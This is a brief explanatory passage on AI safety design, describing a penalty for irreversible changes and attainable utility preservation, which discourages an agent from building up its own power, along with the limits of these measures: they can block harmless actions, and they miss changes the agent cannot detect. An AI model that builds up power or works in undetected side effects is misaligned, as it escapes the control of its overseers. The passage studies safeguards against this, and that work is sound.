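Designers could restore some of the lost caution by adding a separate penalty for irreversible changes, which would apply whether or not the model predicts that anyone would miss what was lost. Nayebi's fourth score serves this purpose. Like other versions of attainable utility preservation, it also discourages the agent from building up its own power. But it can discourage the robot from opening a locked door too, and it only helps the robot avoid changes it can detect.
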